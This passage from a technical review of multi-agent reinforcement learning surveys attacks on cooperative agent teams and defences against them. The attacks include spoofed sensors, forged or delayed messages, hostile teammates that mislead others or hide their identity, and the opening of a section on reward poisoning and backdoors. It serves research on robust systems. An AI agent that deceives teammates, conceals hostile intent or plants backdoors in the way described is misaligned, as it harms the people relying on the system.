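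Attackers have real ways to tamper with an agent's sensor data. Andam and colleagues compare Misalign to intercepting data on its way to the agent, and Hadamard to spoofing satellite positioning or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Chen and colleagues suggest placing a patch on a camera. But these methods do not let an attacker control dozens of numbers independently. In SMAC, an agent receives each enemy's distance, horizontal offset and vertical offset, and the three values must agree geometrically. An attack that shifts each one separately can produce an impossible combination, which a consistency check might catch. An attacker who broke into the robot's software could avoid this limit, but might then be able to control its actions directly.

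The objection is weaker when the error is accidental, since a faulty sensor needs no attacker. The relevant evidence for accidental errors comes from experiments with random noise, where results range from almost no effect with one or two noisy agents to severe losses with noise on the whole team. Worst-case attacks still help a designer find a team's weak points, which is how Zhou and Liu present their method, but they do not show how often an ordinary fault would hit those points.

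Studies also measure the harm in games and simple simulations, mostly as lost return or lost battles. These measures can miss the harm that matters most on a physical system. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines whether false observations make agents violate safety limits, and one of the attacks it tests is designed to raise the predicted reward. A team under such an attack might get more reward than usual while taking risks that its designers had ruled out. A more realistic test would spoof one sensor on one member of a team of physical robots, leave the other sensors working, and record collisions as well as completed tasks.

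## Lost, delayed and falsified messages

Agents that see only part of a situation can fill in the rest by communicating. The team then depends on its communication link as well as its sensors. The link can lose or delay messages, and an attacker who controls one sender can mislead the other agents with false messages.

### How agents learn to communicate

The simplest teams send each other their raw observations. In learned communication, the agents also learn what to send. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical design, which repeats four steps throughout the episode:

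1. Each agent $i$ runs its observation through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers. This list is the message $x_i$.
2. The agent sends the message to its neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$, the agents within a set distance.
3. Each agent combines its own message with those it receives, for example by adding them up.
4. A further network turns the result into a probability for each action.

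With a single exchange per time step, the combined information is

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(x_i H_0 + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} x_j H_1\Big)$$

where $H_0$ and $H_1$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Further exchanges let information travel over several hops. No one specifies what the messages should contain. During training, the gradient runs from the receivers' actions back through the link to the sender's encoder, which settles on whatever numbers help the receivers to earn reward.

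Unlike an observation, a message has a sender, so the receiver can compare it with other messages and ignore it if it seems wrong. A network that receives only the sum of all messages loses much of this advantage. The meaning of a learned message is also a convention from one training run, whereas a sensor reading has a physical meaning.

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked vehicles that detect objects together by sharing the internal features of their networks. The vehicles learn from labelled data, not by reinforcement, but their messages arise in much the same way. When the researchers computed false messages on a separately trained copy of the network and sent them to the original, its detection precision fell only from 82.2 to 81.3. When they trained the copy to produce messages resembling intercepted ones, precision fell to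 72.5. A code private to one network thus makes forgery harder for outsiders, but it also makes it harder for engineers to tell whether a message is plausible.

### Lost messages

In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) trained teams with a perfect communication link, then let each message arrive only with probability $p$. The agents share raw observations. When a message is missing, a predictor estimates its content from earlier observations, and the policy acts on the estimate as if it were the actual message.

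The standard predictor gives every training step equal weight. Kafadar and colleagues give more weight to steps where the team's action turned out better than expected. The weight is proportional to $\max(0, 1 + \lambda \hat{A}_t)$, where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action over the policy's average. The table gives average returns, where values closer to zero are better.

| Task | All messages | One in five, standard | One in five, weighted | None, standard | None, weighted |
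|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −24.4 | −35.9 | −26.3 | −102.6 | −37.5 |
| Two agents, one axis each | −153.8 | −171.4 | −163.5 | −213.8 | −188.9 |
| Four agents, one axis each | −834.4 | −981.7 | −937.0 | −1264.4 | −1133.6 |
| Three agents, each seeing itself | −423.4 | −421.5 | −423.5 | −422.0 | −424.6 |
| Speaker Listener | −27.2 | −26.6 | −29.0 | −27.0 | −27.4 |

In HearSee, one agent sees the target but not its own position, and the other sees positions but not the target. Without messages, the standard team's return was four times as negative as with them. The weighted predictor prevented most of this loss, but the weighting may not be the only cause, because the two predictors also trained with different batch sizes.

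In the three tasks where performance fell without any messages, receiving one message in five removed between 66% and 85% of the standard team's loss. But the experiment drops each message independently, so even at that rate the chance of losing ten in a row is only 11%. A wall or a jammer that blocks the link for a long stretch would be closer to the condition with no messages, even if the same share of messages were lost overall.

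Performance on the last two tasks barely fell. This is puzzling in Speaker Listener, where the listener cannot see its goal. The trained team may have made little use of the speaker's messages even when all of them arrived.

*HALight* (2026), a method for controlling traffic signals, also trained its agents with perfect communication. In tests, losing up to half of the messages from neighbouring junctions changed the average travel time by less than about 0.6 seconds. Here too, either the agents cope well with missing messages or each signal already gets most of the information it needs from its own junction. Removing every message would help to distinguish between these explanations.

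Frequent replanning may also reduce the effect of lost messages. The robots in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) plan only a few steps ahead and revise the plan as messages arrive. Teams of four robots trained with no messages lost, and their performance then declined gradually as more messages were dropped. With 95% of messages dropped, only one robot completed the task in the example shown.

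*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes several other methods for handling lost messages. One prepares the team for losses by randomly dropping messages during training. Another stores earlier messages in a buffer so that they remain available.

### Delay and limited range

Lost and delayed messages both leave the receiver with older information. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) measures this by the age of the information, the time since the sender made the observation. The age grows by one with every step in which no message arrives. When a message arrives, the age drops to the time that message took. If a team-mate moves half a metre per step and its last report is four steps old, it may be two metres from where the receiver expects it.

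Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, compare a delayed message with two alternatives. The communication gain $V^g$ is the difference in expected return between having the message and having none. The delay cost $V^c$ measures how far the receiver's action probabilities move when the delayed message replaces a current one. The score of a message is

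$$c = V^g - \lambda V^c$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the delay cost. Their method, CDCMA, requests messages only from team-mates with a positive predicted score. Senders also include a forecast of their own future observations. In a test with the longest delays, performance improved as the forecast grew to cover the maximum delay of five steps and worsened beyond that, probably because errors accumulate in longer forecasts.

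One of their experiments trains teams on the easiest of four delay distributions and tests them on harder ones. They also report scores for teams that apparently trained on the hardest distribution. These scores serve as a control, which the tests with changed StarCraft opponents lacked. The table gives average rewards in a navigation task for four of the eight methods.

| Method | Trained and tested on easiest | Trained on easiest, tested on hardest | Trained and tested on hardest |
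|---|---|---|---|
| CDCMA | −1.70 | −1.93 | −1.89 |
| TGCNet | −2.08 | −2.65 | −2.56 |
| T2MAC | −2.23 | −2.74 | −2.53 |
| G2ANet | −2.24 | −3.01 | −2.94 |

G2ANet's score fell by 0.77 when the delays became harder. Training on those delays would have recovered only 0.07, so the other 0.70 reflects a harder task. For six of the eight methods, most of the drop came from the harder task. The other two had erratic scores, and the smaller differences are uncertain because each method had only four training runs. Long delays seem to hurt a team mainly because its information is older, which more training cannot change.

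When communication range is limited, whether a message is lost depends on where the agents are. If three robots form a chain and the middle one drives away, the outer two lose contact until it returns or they move closer together. These gaps are likely to last longer than random losses, and they occur when the team is spread out and its members cannot see one another.

In a task where six agents must cover one side of a divided map, Blumenkamp and Prorok found that teams trained with communication earned a reward of 52.9 per agent, while teams trained without it earned 38.9. A team that trains with communication and then loses it could do even worse, because it never learned to act without it. Blumenkamp and Prorok kept the communication range fixed, so their results do not show how shortening it would affect performance.

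### One dishonest sender

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that controls one agent's messages but not its movements. The attacker is trained as an adversary, with a penalty for messages that differ greatly from the originals. In a hunting game with three predators, it lowered the return of a team using CommNet, an early method of learned communication, by 40% in one version and 33% in another. At the start of training, the attacker's messages were little more than random noise and had no obvious effect. In a traffic game, the attack reduced the success rate of another method, TarMAC, from 99.9% to 87.2% on an easy map and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a harder one.

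In Tu and colleagues' experiments with vehicles that share messages, an attack did less harm when there were more honest senders. The attacker could change each number in its message by at most 0.1. With one attacker and one honest vehicle, detection precision fell from 82.2 to 7.6. With one attacker and five honest vehicles, it fell only from 92.9 to 76.2, because the network averages the messages and the false one has less weight. Random noise of the same size had no effect in either case.

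Even a large team can be vulnerable, because a message with no size limit can dominate an average. Blumenkamp and Prorok set no such limit. They trained a cooperative team in which each agent worked for the sum of everyone's rewards, then replaced one agent with a selfish one that maximised only its own reward, while the rest stopped learning. The selfish agent was dishonest but did not aim to harm the team. The table gives the average return of the cooperative agents, followed by that of the selfish one.

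| Task | No selfish agent | Selfish, cannot send | Selfish, can send | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 6 agents | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Divided coverage, 6 agents | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning, 16 agents | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

In path planning, a selfish agent lowered the others' performance by about one point when it could not send messages and by about twenty when it could. To find out what it was sending, the researchers trained a network to reconstruct observations from the cooperative agents' messages. When they applied this network to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false maps, which for example marked cells as covered when they were not. The selfish agent gained nothing from sending messages when it and the cooperative agents had separate areas and did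 not compete for reward.

Retraining the cooperative agents restored most of their return and left the selfish agent worse off than if it had been silent. But the selfish agent did not get another chance to adapt, so the result does not show which side would win if both kept learning.

More recently, Standen and colleagues varied how often their gradient-guided attacks falsified a message. In two hunting games, attacking more often did at least as much damage. On a large traffic map, the same attacks lost their effect at high rates, and a simpler attack worked better. Some attacks delayed the team's success without preventing it, a harm that a success rate alone would not show.

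### Checking messages for consistency

Encryption can keep outsiders off the link, but it does not help if the attacker controls the sender, so the receiver has to judge the content of each message. A consistency filter compares each message with the receiver's own observations and the other messages, and reduces the influence of any that do not fit. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, use a statistical model to estimate the probability that each partner is truthful. Xue and colleagues object that this approach works only for certain network designs and that its performance against carefully designed attacks is unclear.

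Their own filter has a detector, which flags suspicious messages, and a reconstructor, which replaces them with an estimate of the original. Both learn from examples labelled as honest or false. With the filter, TarMAC's success rate under attack rose from 87.2% to 96.4% on the easy map. But after retraining with the filter in place, the attacker lowered the returns of the two CommNet teams by about 30% and 20%.

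Xue and colleagues then trained a set of attackers and filters against one another. Against a range of attackers, the resulting defence scored 2% higher than a single filter in one version of the hunting game and 11% higher in the other. The gains are modest, and a new kind of attacker might still get past the defence.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, propose a defence that does not need to identify the false messages. Their ablated message ensemble works as follows:

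1. During training, the agent sees only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step and learns to act on them.
2. In use, it forms every possible subset of $k$ messages from all those it has received.
3. It runs the same policy once for each subset, which gives one proposed action per subset.
4. It takes the action with the most votes. If actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, it takes the median of each component.

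Suppose the team has $N$ agents, so each receives $N-1$ messages, and an attacker can change up to $C$ of them in any way. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, meaning that they contain no false message:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Some value of $k$ satisfies this whenever fewer than half of the messages an honest agent receives are false, or $C < (N-1)/2$. A team of three gets no protection, because one lying agent sends one of the two messages each honest agent receives.

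With nine senders, two of them corrupted, there are $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ subsets of two messages. Seven senders are honest, so $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ subsets are clean and the other 15 contain at least one false message. The condition holds because 21 is more than half of the 36. The next table gives the number of clean subsets for other cases, with the cases that satisfy the condition in bold.

| Subset size | Total | 1 corrupted | 2 corrupted | 3 corrupted | 4 corrupted |
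|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 9 | **8** | **7** | **6** | **5** |
| $k = 2$ | 36 | **28** | **21** | 15 | 10 |
| $k = 3$ | 84 | **56** | 35 | 20 | 10 |

For discrete actions, it is not enough for most subsets to be clean, because the clean subsets may disagree. If 11 of the 21 clean subsets produce the action "left" and 10 produce "right", an attacker who makes all 15 contaminated subsets produce "forward" wins the vote. The guarantee therefore requires the winning action to have more votes than there are contaminated subsets, here at least 16, so that at least one vote comes from a clean subset. The agent can check this at every step by counting votes, provided it knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted senders.

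If the condition holds at every step, the team's return with discrete actions is no lower than the worst return the policy could get using honest subsets of $k$ messages. With continuous actions, the weaker guarantee is that each component of the action lies between values given by clean subsets, which Sun and colleagues consider reasonably safe in many tasks. For example, if honest messages lead to speeds of 40 or 50 miles per hour, then 45 is fine. But if a robot must steer around an obstacle, 11 clean subsets may give −1 for left while 10 give +1 for right. If the other 15 subsets give 0, the median is 0, which satisfies the guarantee but steers the robot into the obstacle.

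Sun and colleagues tested the method with $k = 2$ in a food-gathering game with nine agents and an inventory task with ten. With one or two false messages, the victim earned about as much reward as it did without an attack. Undefended agents earned much less, sometimes less than agents that never communicated. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still did better than the alternatives.

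Voting may not be the only source of protection. In the food game with two false messages, an agent that used a single random subset of messages, without a vote, still earned much more than an undefended one. Only 15 of the 28 possible subsets were free of false messages, so the agent must often have received a false message. Learning to act on just two messages may have made it less dependent on any single message.

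In the same game, agents with smaller subsets earned less reward when nobody attacked, because they could use less of what the others knew. The vote also depends on honest messages overlapping enough to support similar decisions. If only one of nine senders has seen a hazard, its warning appears in 8 of the 36 two-message subsets, and the other 28 can outvote it. The vote can't be used in HearSee, where each agent has only one partner. Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several subset sizes and switching to a smaller one when the team needs more protection.

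## Faulty and hostile teammates

Even when sensors and messages are reliable, a team member may do the wrong thing, for example because its motor jams, its controller crashes, or an intruder takes it over. The others can work with a competent partner once they understand its different conventions, but with a faulty or hostile member they can only limit the damage.

### Kinds of faulty member

An action perturbation mixes an agent's trained policy $\pi_i$ with a substitute policy $\hat{\pi}_i$, which chooses the action with probability $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the agent is healthy, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the substitute chooses every action. The substitute policy determines the kind of fault.

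| Member | What the substitute policy does | Example with foraging robots |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Nothing | A battery dies |
| Random | Picks every action equally often | A corrupted controller sends the robot in arbitrary directions |
| Hostile | Lowers the team's return as far as it can | The robot leaves each item just before the others can collect it |
| Steering | Leads the others to take particular bad actions | The robot draws the others towards an empty corner |

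Losing an agent, often called agent dropout, matters little if the others can do its work. But a stopped robot can also get in the way. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* switched collisions off in its foraging tests because a hostile agent could block or ram the others and cause a permanent deadlock. A robot that broke down in a doorway could cause the same deadlock.

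A fault's effect depends on how long it lasts, which the budget $\epsilon$ does not specify. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) triggers faults independently at each step with a fixed probability. In the Byzantine game, by contrast, one agent is either honest or hostile for the whole episode. If an agent must hold one end of a load for ten steps and each step has a 20% chance of a fault, it succeeds 11% of the time. If it is instead faulty throughout 20% of episodes and healthy in the rest, it succeeds 80% of the time. For a task that needs only one correct action in ten steps, the intermittent fault is almost harmless, while the lasting one still causes failure in 20% of episodes.

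### Why the others misread it

During centralised training, agents learn what to expect of team-mates whose actions they often cannot see. Mguni and colleagues trace the vulnerability of trained teams to this habit. An agent's estimate of the value of an action is an average over what the others are likely to do:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[\,Q(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \mid h_i\,\big]$$

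Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ is their trained policies. If one member switches to a substitute policy, the average uses the wrong probabilities, and a team that has stopped learning does not correct them.

Suppose that at each step an agent can work alone and earn 0.6, or work with a partner and earn 1 if the partner does its part and 0 if it doesn't. In training, the partner always does its part, so the agent learns that joint work is worth 1. If the partner later stops, the agent would earn more by working alone, but it hasn't learned to switch because it never saw a partner stop in training.

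A hostile member can exploit the same expectations. In a battle between four Marines and three enemies, one hostile Marine moved down the map and drew two of its teammates away from the fight, leaving the remaining Marine to face all three enemies alone. The team had learned with MADDPG and had trained only with cooperative members, where following each other presumably made sense.

Adversarial policies first appeared in competitive games, such as the contests between simulated humanoid robots that Gleave and colleagues studied. Players in these games have at least trained against opponents rewarded for beating them, whereas an ordinary cooperative team has never trained with a member that works against the team.

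### Steering a team into failure

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, train one hostile member to change what the others do. The attacker does not know the victims' networks or rewards, cannot alter their observations and cannot choose which agent to control. It does see the full state and its own reward while it trains. The attack works as follows:

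1. A predictor learns from recorded play how each victim will act next, given the state and everyone's current actions.
2. A second learning agent, the oracle, picks a target action for each victim. It earns the attacker's reward, so by trial and error it finds combinations of victims' actions that hurt the team in the long run.
3. The hostile agent earns the attacker's reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for bringing the victims' predicted actions closer to their targets.
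4. After training, the hostile agent acts on its own observations, without the predictor or the oracle.

An obvious measure of influence is the mutual information between the attacker's action $a^\alpha$ and a victim's next action $a^\nu$. Leaving out the conditions on the state and the victims' current actions, it is

$$I(a^\alpha; a^\nu) = H(a^\nu) - H(a^\nu \mid a^\alpha)$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty. This measure is a poor goal for an attacker. The attacker can reduce the second term by choosing actions that match what the victims were going to do anyway, which changes nothing. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term. Maximising the first term alone would push the victims towards random behaviour, so they replace randomness with the oracle's targets. In one simulated robot task, an attacker that kept the second term did worse than one that had no influence bonus at all.

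The researchers tested the attack on ten small e-puck2 robots that had to gather in one place, a rare test on physical machines. They trained the team and the attacker in simulation and then ran each attack ten times on the real robots. The attacker's reward was the distance between all the robots. The new attack scored on average 5.43 points more than the best of four earlier ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove off and the other nine gathered as usual. In the run shown for the new attack, only one of the nine honest robots joined the hostile robot, and the other eight still met.

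In simulation, the attack did better than earlier ones on ten of twelve tasks. Six of the twelve were in SMAC, and six used robots in which different agents control different joints. In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the victims split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The group that arrived first died, and the survivors then spread their fire over many targets. These comparisons rank the attacks but do not measure how much each one lowers a team's return compared with no attack.

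The oracle picks whatever targets lower the team's performance, so the "chosen failure" is not one that a person specified in advance, such as the robots ending up in a certain corner. Giving the attacker fixed targets would be a small change to the method but a harder test of its control over the victims.

*CuDA2* (2024) places traitors in the team whose objective is the opposite of the victims'. They do not need to alter the environment or the victims directly. The attack uses random network distillation, a standard measure of novelty, in which one network learns to predict the output of another with random, fixed weights. Both networks take the victims' state as input. Predictions are poor for unfamiliar states, so a traitor that seeks large errors looks for situations the victims have rarely visited. Agents from separate training runs in Overcooked accidentally lead each other into such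 situations and score lower as a result, and a traitor could do this deliberately. Novelty is only a rough guide to harm, though, because an unfamiliar state may still be easy.

### Hidden types and beliefs

A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including against the team, and the others do not know which member it is. The Byzantine game gives each agent $i$ a hidden type $\theta_i$, which is 0 if the agent is honest and 1 if an adversary controls it. Chance draws the types from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ at the start of an episode, and they stay the same until the end. The actions that reach the environment come from

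$$\bar{\pi}_i = (1-\theta_i)\,\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i, b_i) + \theta_i\,\hat{\pi}_i(\cdot \mid h_i, \theta)$$

This is the earlier mixture with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0 or 1 for the whole episode. The adversary knows the types, but each honest agent has only a belief $b_i = p(\theta \mid h_i)$, the probability it assigns to each combination of types given its own history $h_i$. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule as it observes more.

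Earlier robust methods, as the paper interprets them, weight the possible types by the prior throughout the episode. The paper weights them by the current belief. With $V_\theta(s)$ as the expected return from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$, the two goals are

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid h)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

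The left-hand goal leads to an *ex ante* equilibrium and the right-hand goal to an *ex interim* one. The paper proves that both exist when the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite and agents may choose actions at random.

A game from the experiments shows why honest agents need randomness. Two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they succeed if they choose the same action, and in the other if they choose different ones. Suppose each success earns one point. Two honest agents that follow a common rule can earn 100. If one agent is a traitor that has learned the rule, it makes every round fail and the score is 0. An honest agent that flips a coin to choose its action succeeds about half the time whatever the traitor does, and scores about 50. An honest agent therefore does best by following the rule with an honest partner and flipping a coin with a traitor, so it needs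 some idea of which kind of partner it has.

The paper also proves that, as time goes to infinity, acting on beliefs is at least as good as acting on the prior. The proof relies on the beliefs converging to the truth, which requires hostile and honest members to produce different histories. No observer could identify a traitor that copied honest behaviour perfectly, but such a traitor would do no harm. The result also guarantees little early in an episode, when beliefs are weakest and rewards are discounted least.

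### How EIR-MAPPO learns, and what it gains

EIR-MAPPO, short for *ex interim* robust MAPPO, approximates this equilibrium with neural networks:

1. At the start of each training episode, the program draws the types. Half the time everyone is honest. Otherwise one agent, chosen at random, is hostile.
2. Each agent passes its history through a belief network, which estimates who is hostile. The program knows the true types in training, so it can train this network on labelled examples.
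3. Each honest agent feeds its observation and its belief into its policy. A separate adversarial policy acts for the hostile agent and learns to lower the team's return.
4. The adversary learns faster than the team. It updates after every batch of episodes, and the team only after every fifth or tenth.

After training, the researchers froze the team, including its belief networks, and trained a new adversary to control each agent in turn. They tested the team in the matching game, Level-Based Foraging with four agents, and the battle of four Marines against three, where an adversary controlling one Marine leaves three loyal Marines against three. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward that a team under attack can reach, which is 50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in the battle. Without an attack, its reward was about the same as plain MAPPO's. Across a wider set of disturbances,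 including random teammates and noisy observations, its average reward was about 6% above the baselines in the first two environments and 25% above them in the battle.

A version without the learned beliefs, trained on the same mixture of honest and hostile episodes, did much worse under attack. In the battle, the traitor advanced as if to help, and two half-healthy Marines retreated behind it, leaving a weaker Marine exposed to an immediate death. Another version received the true types and did no better than EIR-MAPPO, so the learned beliefs seem to provide most of the benefit of knowing the traitor.

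However, the published settings list a recurrent network, which has memory, for the beliefs and a network without memory for the policies. Removing the beliefs may therefore have also removed the agents' only memory. A fairer comparison would give the version without beliefs a recurrent policy of the same size. If it then performed as well as the version with beliefs, memory would explain the gain, and the explicit beliefs would be one convenient way to use it.

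### Faults that move between agents

If an agent's type is fixed, its past behaviour can be used to form a more confident belief about that type. But past behaviour is little evidence of who is faulty now if the fault can move to another agent at the next step.

Mguni and colleagues developed MARTA, a method that trains agents to cope with malfunctioning teammates. One extra learner, the Switcher, decides at each step whether to trigger a fault and in which agent. Another, the Adversary, supplies the faulty actions, which may be random or as harmful as possible. The Switcher receives a penalty $c$ for each fault, so it learns to trigger faults when they do the most harm. In a traffic game, it concentrated them at intersections and at the roads' entry and exit points.

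When one fixed agent failed with a constant probability, MARTA and EIR-MAPPO performed about equally well. When any agent could fail at any step, MARTA did better in all four environments, measured by collisions, failures, captures or focused fire, depending on the environment. MARTA's developers ran the test, with three training runs per method. Letting any agent fail at any step also violated EIR-MAPPO's explicit assumption that each agent's type is fixed, so the result shows a limit of the fixed-type model more than a flaw in how the team learns it.

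Under the same faults, adding MARTA to QMIX raised final performance by 11% in the traffic game, 21% in a pursuit game and 45% in foraging. In StarCraft, the gain was 115% with three Marines and 9% with eight. Mguni and colleagues suggest that one failure matters more in a small team because fewer teammates can make up for it. The StarCraft results fit that explanation, but percentage gains also look large when the baseline is weak.

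### Does caution cost an honest team?

Protection against a traitor seems to have a price, and the argument for it can be set out in steps:

1. Members of a good team earn more than they would separately, because each one relies on the others.
2. A traitor can exploit that reliance.
3. The others cannot identify the traitor before it does serious damage.
4. A team that must withstand a traitor therefore has to rely less on every member, and it earns less when all of them are honest.

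The strength of the first premise depends on the task. Agents that can each finish the job alone lose little by being cautious, but in the matching game, ignoring the partner halves the score. The Marine and robot experiments support the second premise, although the reported damage in the physical robot tests was modest.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The table gives the total reward over 20 steps for the earlier agent, which earns 1 per step from joint work with an honest partner, 0 from joint work with a traitor, and 0.6 alone.

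| Behaviour | Honest partner | Traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Always works jointly | 20 | 0 |
| Always works alone | 12 | 12 |
| Works jointly, identifies a traitor after 5 steps | 20 | 9 |

If detection is reliable, the honest pair loses nothing and the fourth step of the argument fails. EIR-MAPPO's results fit this pattern because it withstood traitors and matched MAPPO when there were none. But the researchers selected saved models that were more robust without losing cooperative reward. The results therefore show that a team can have both, but are weaker evidence of how often training produces such a team.

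Detection also has to be accurate. If the agent wrongly gives up on 10% of honest partners after five steps, its average with honest partners falls from 20 to 19.4. This hardly matters if half of all partners are traitors, but if only 1% are, the agent averages 19.3 overall, less than the 19.8 it would get by always working jointly. At that rate, detection helps only if false alarms affect fewer than about 1.5% of honest partners. An agent that learned its beliefs where traitors are common will also overestimate the chance of meeting one where they are rare. Evidence that is nine times as likely from a team with a traitor as from an honest one justifies 90% confidence that a team contains a traitor if half of all teams do, as in EIR-MAPPO's training, but only 8% if one team in a hundred does.

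Methods that guard against all other agents at once provide the clearest evidence that robustness can reduce performance. M3DDPG, a robust version of MADDPG, trains each agent against harmful changes to the actions of all the others. In the Byzantine study, M3DDPG could not learn the cooperative tasks when the budget for these changes was large, so it was trained with the largest budget that preserved full cooperation. MARTA's cost $c$ adjusts the same trade-off between robustness and performance. As $c$ approaches zero, the Switcher can profitably trigger faults everywhere, and the agents become very cautious. In the voting defence against false messages, agents that used less of the information they received also earned less reward when nobody attacked.

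### Can a traitor pass as honest?

A hostile teammate can delay detection by behaving well most of the time. The other agents also do not see what it sees, so they may mistake an odd action for a sensible reaction to something outside their view.

Suppose an honest agent leaves its post in 10% of steps for reasons the others cannot check, and a traitor leaves in 50%. Each departure multiplies the odds that the agent is a traitor by five, and each step at the post nearly halves them. An observer who initially assigns a 1% probability to the agent being a traitor needs about 13 steps on average to reach 90%. By then the traitor has made about five more departures than an honest agent would have. If the traitor leaves in only 20% of steps, the observer needs about 150 steps, and the traitor makes about 15 extra departures. If each departure does the same harm, the traitor that leaves less often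 does more total damage, provided the episode is long enough. In a 20-step episode, it would make only about two extra departures, compared with about five for the traitor that leaves in 50% of steps.

Each adversary in the EIR-MAPPO tests trained against the frozen team and its belief networks, so it could have learned to hide its identity. None did much better than an attacker whose identity the team knew. This is encouraging, but reinforcement learning may fail to find a strategy that requires behaving well for a long time before a single betrayal, so the results give only a lower bound on the damage a capable traitor could do.

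Even a team that knows which member is a traitor may not know how much damage that member could do. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team with a central policy that learns over repeated episodes while some members replace their assigned actions. The team sees its planned actions, the states and the rewards, but not the replacements. For example, a robot might carry loads along either of two routes with a partner known to be a traitor. The partner could ruin deliveries on only one of the routes, but it cooperates on both, so every delivery earns a reward of 1 and the records are the same whichever route is dangerous. No method can learn from those records which route is safe. On average, the robot will take at least one of the routes at least half the time, and that route could be the dangerous one.

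Sun and Wang prove a result of this form. They define security regret as the total shortfall, over all episodes, between the best return that a policy could guarantee against the worst attack and the return that each chosen policy guarantees. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\mathrm{sec}}_K = \mathrm{Reg}_K + D_K$$

$\mathrm{Reg}_K$ compares that best guaranteed return with the team's expected return under the attacks it faced. $D_K$ measures how much worse those attacks could have been. In the example, $\mathrm{Reg}_K$ is zero and $D_K$ can grow with every episode. If the traitor always chooses the most damaging attack, $D_K$ is zero, and the paper's algorithm can learn a secure policy without identifying the traitor. That guarantee assumes a planning step for which the paper gives no efficient method. The work is theoretical, and no teams were trained.

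The timing of the traitor's choice also matters. In Sun and Wang's main model, the traitor sees the team's planned action before replacing its own part of it, so the team gains nothing from acting at random. In the matching game, flipping a coin guarantees a score of 50 only if both sides choose at the same moment. A traitor that saw the result of the flip could spoil every round and reduce the guaranteed score to 0. An intruder that can read the team's plans is therefore more dangerous than the adversaries in the Byzantine game, even if both control the same robot.

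## Tampering during training: poisoned rewards, poisoned data and backdoors

A designer can end an attack on a trained team's sensors, messages or members by removing the cause, but an attack during training leaves its effect in the policy. The team can then misbehave later even if all its parts work and nobody is interfering. Ordinary tests may miss the harm if it appears only in situations the tests leave out, or if the tests score the team with the same falsified rewards it learned from.

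The attacker can interfere at several points:

- Reward poisoning changes the rewards that the agents learn from.
- Data poisoning changes any part of the recorded experience, including observations and actions.
- Action manipulation replaces an agent's action before it reaches the environment. The agent then credits its own choice with the result of a different one.
- A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. The policy behaves normally until the trigger occurs and then follows the attacker's plan.

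An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the data or by editing the network's parameters. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) calls editing the parameters "model poisoning" and describes data poisoning as more realistic because it requires no control over the learning algorithm.

### Changing recorded rewards

In offline learning, agents learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how an attacker can choose a joint action and alter the recorded rewards so that each agent's part in it becomes dominant, meaning it is that agent's best choice whatever the others do.

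Suppose two robots can each lift a load or wait. Rewards range from 0 to 10, and the records give both robots these averages:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 8 | 2 |
| Robot 1 waits | 2 | 4 |

The attacker wants both robots to wait and wants waiting to look better by a margin $\iota$ of 1. If the partner waits, waiting already earns 4 and lifting earns 2. If the partner lifts, waiting earns 2 and lifting earns 8, so the attacker must close a gap of 6 and add the margin. In general, the change needed for agent $i$ when the others play $a_{-i}$ is

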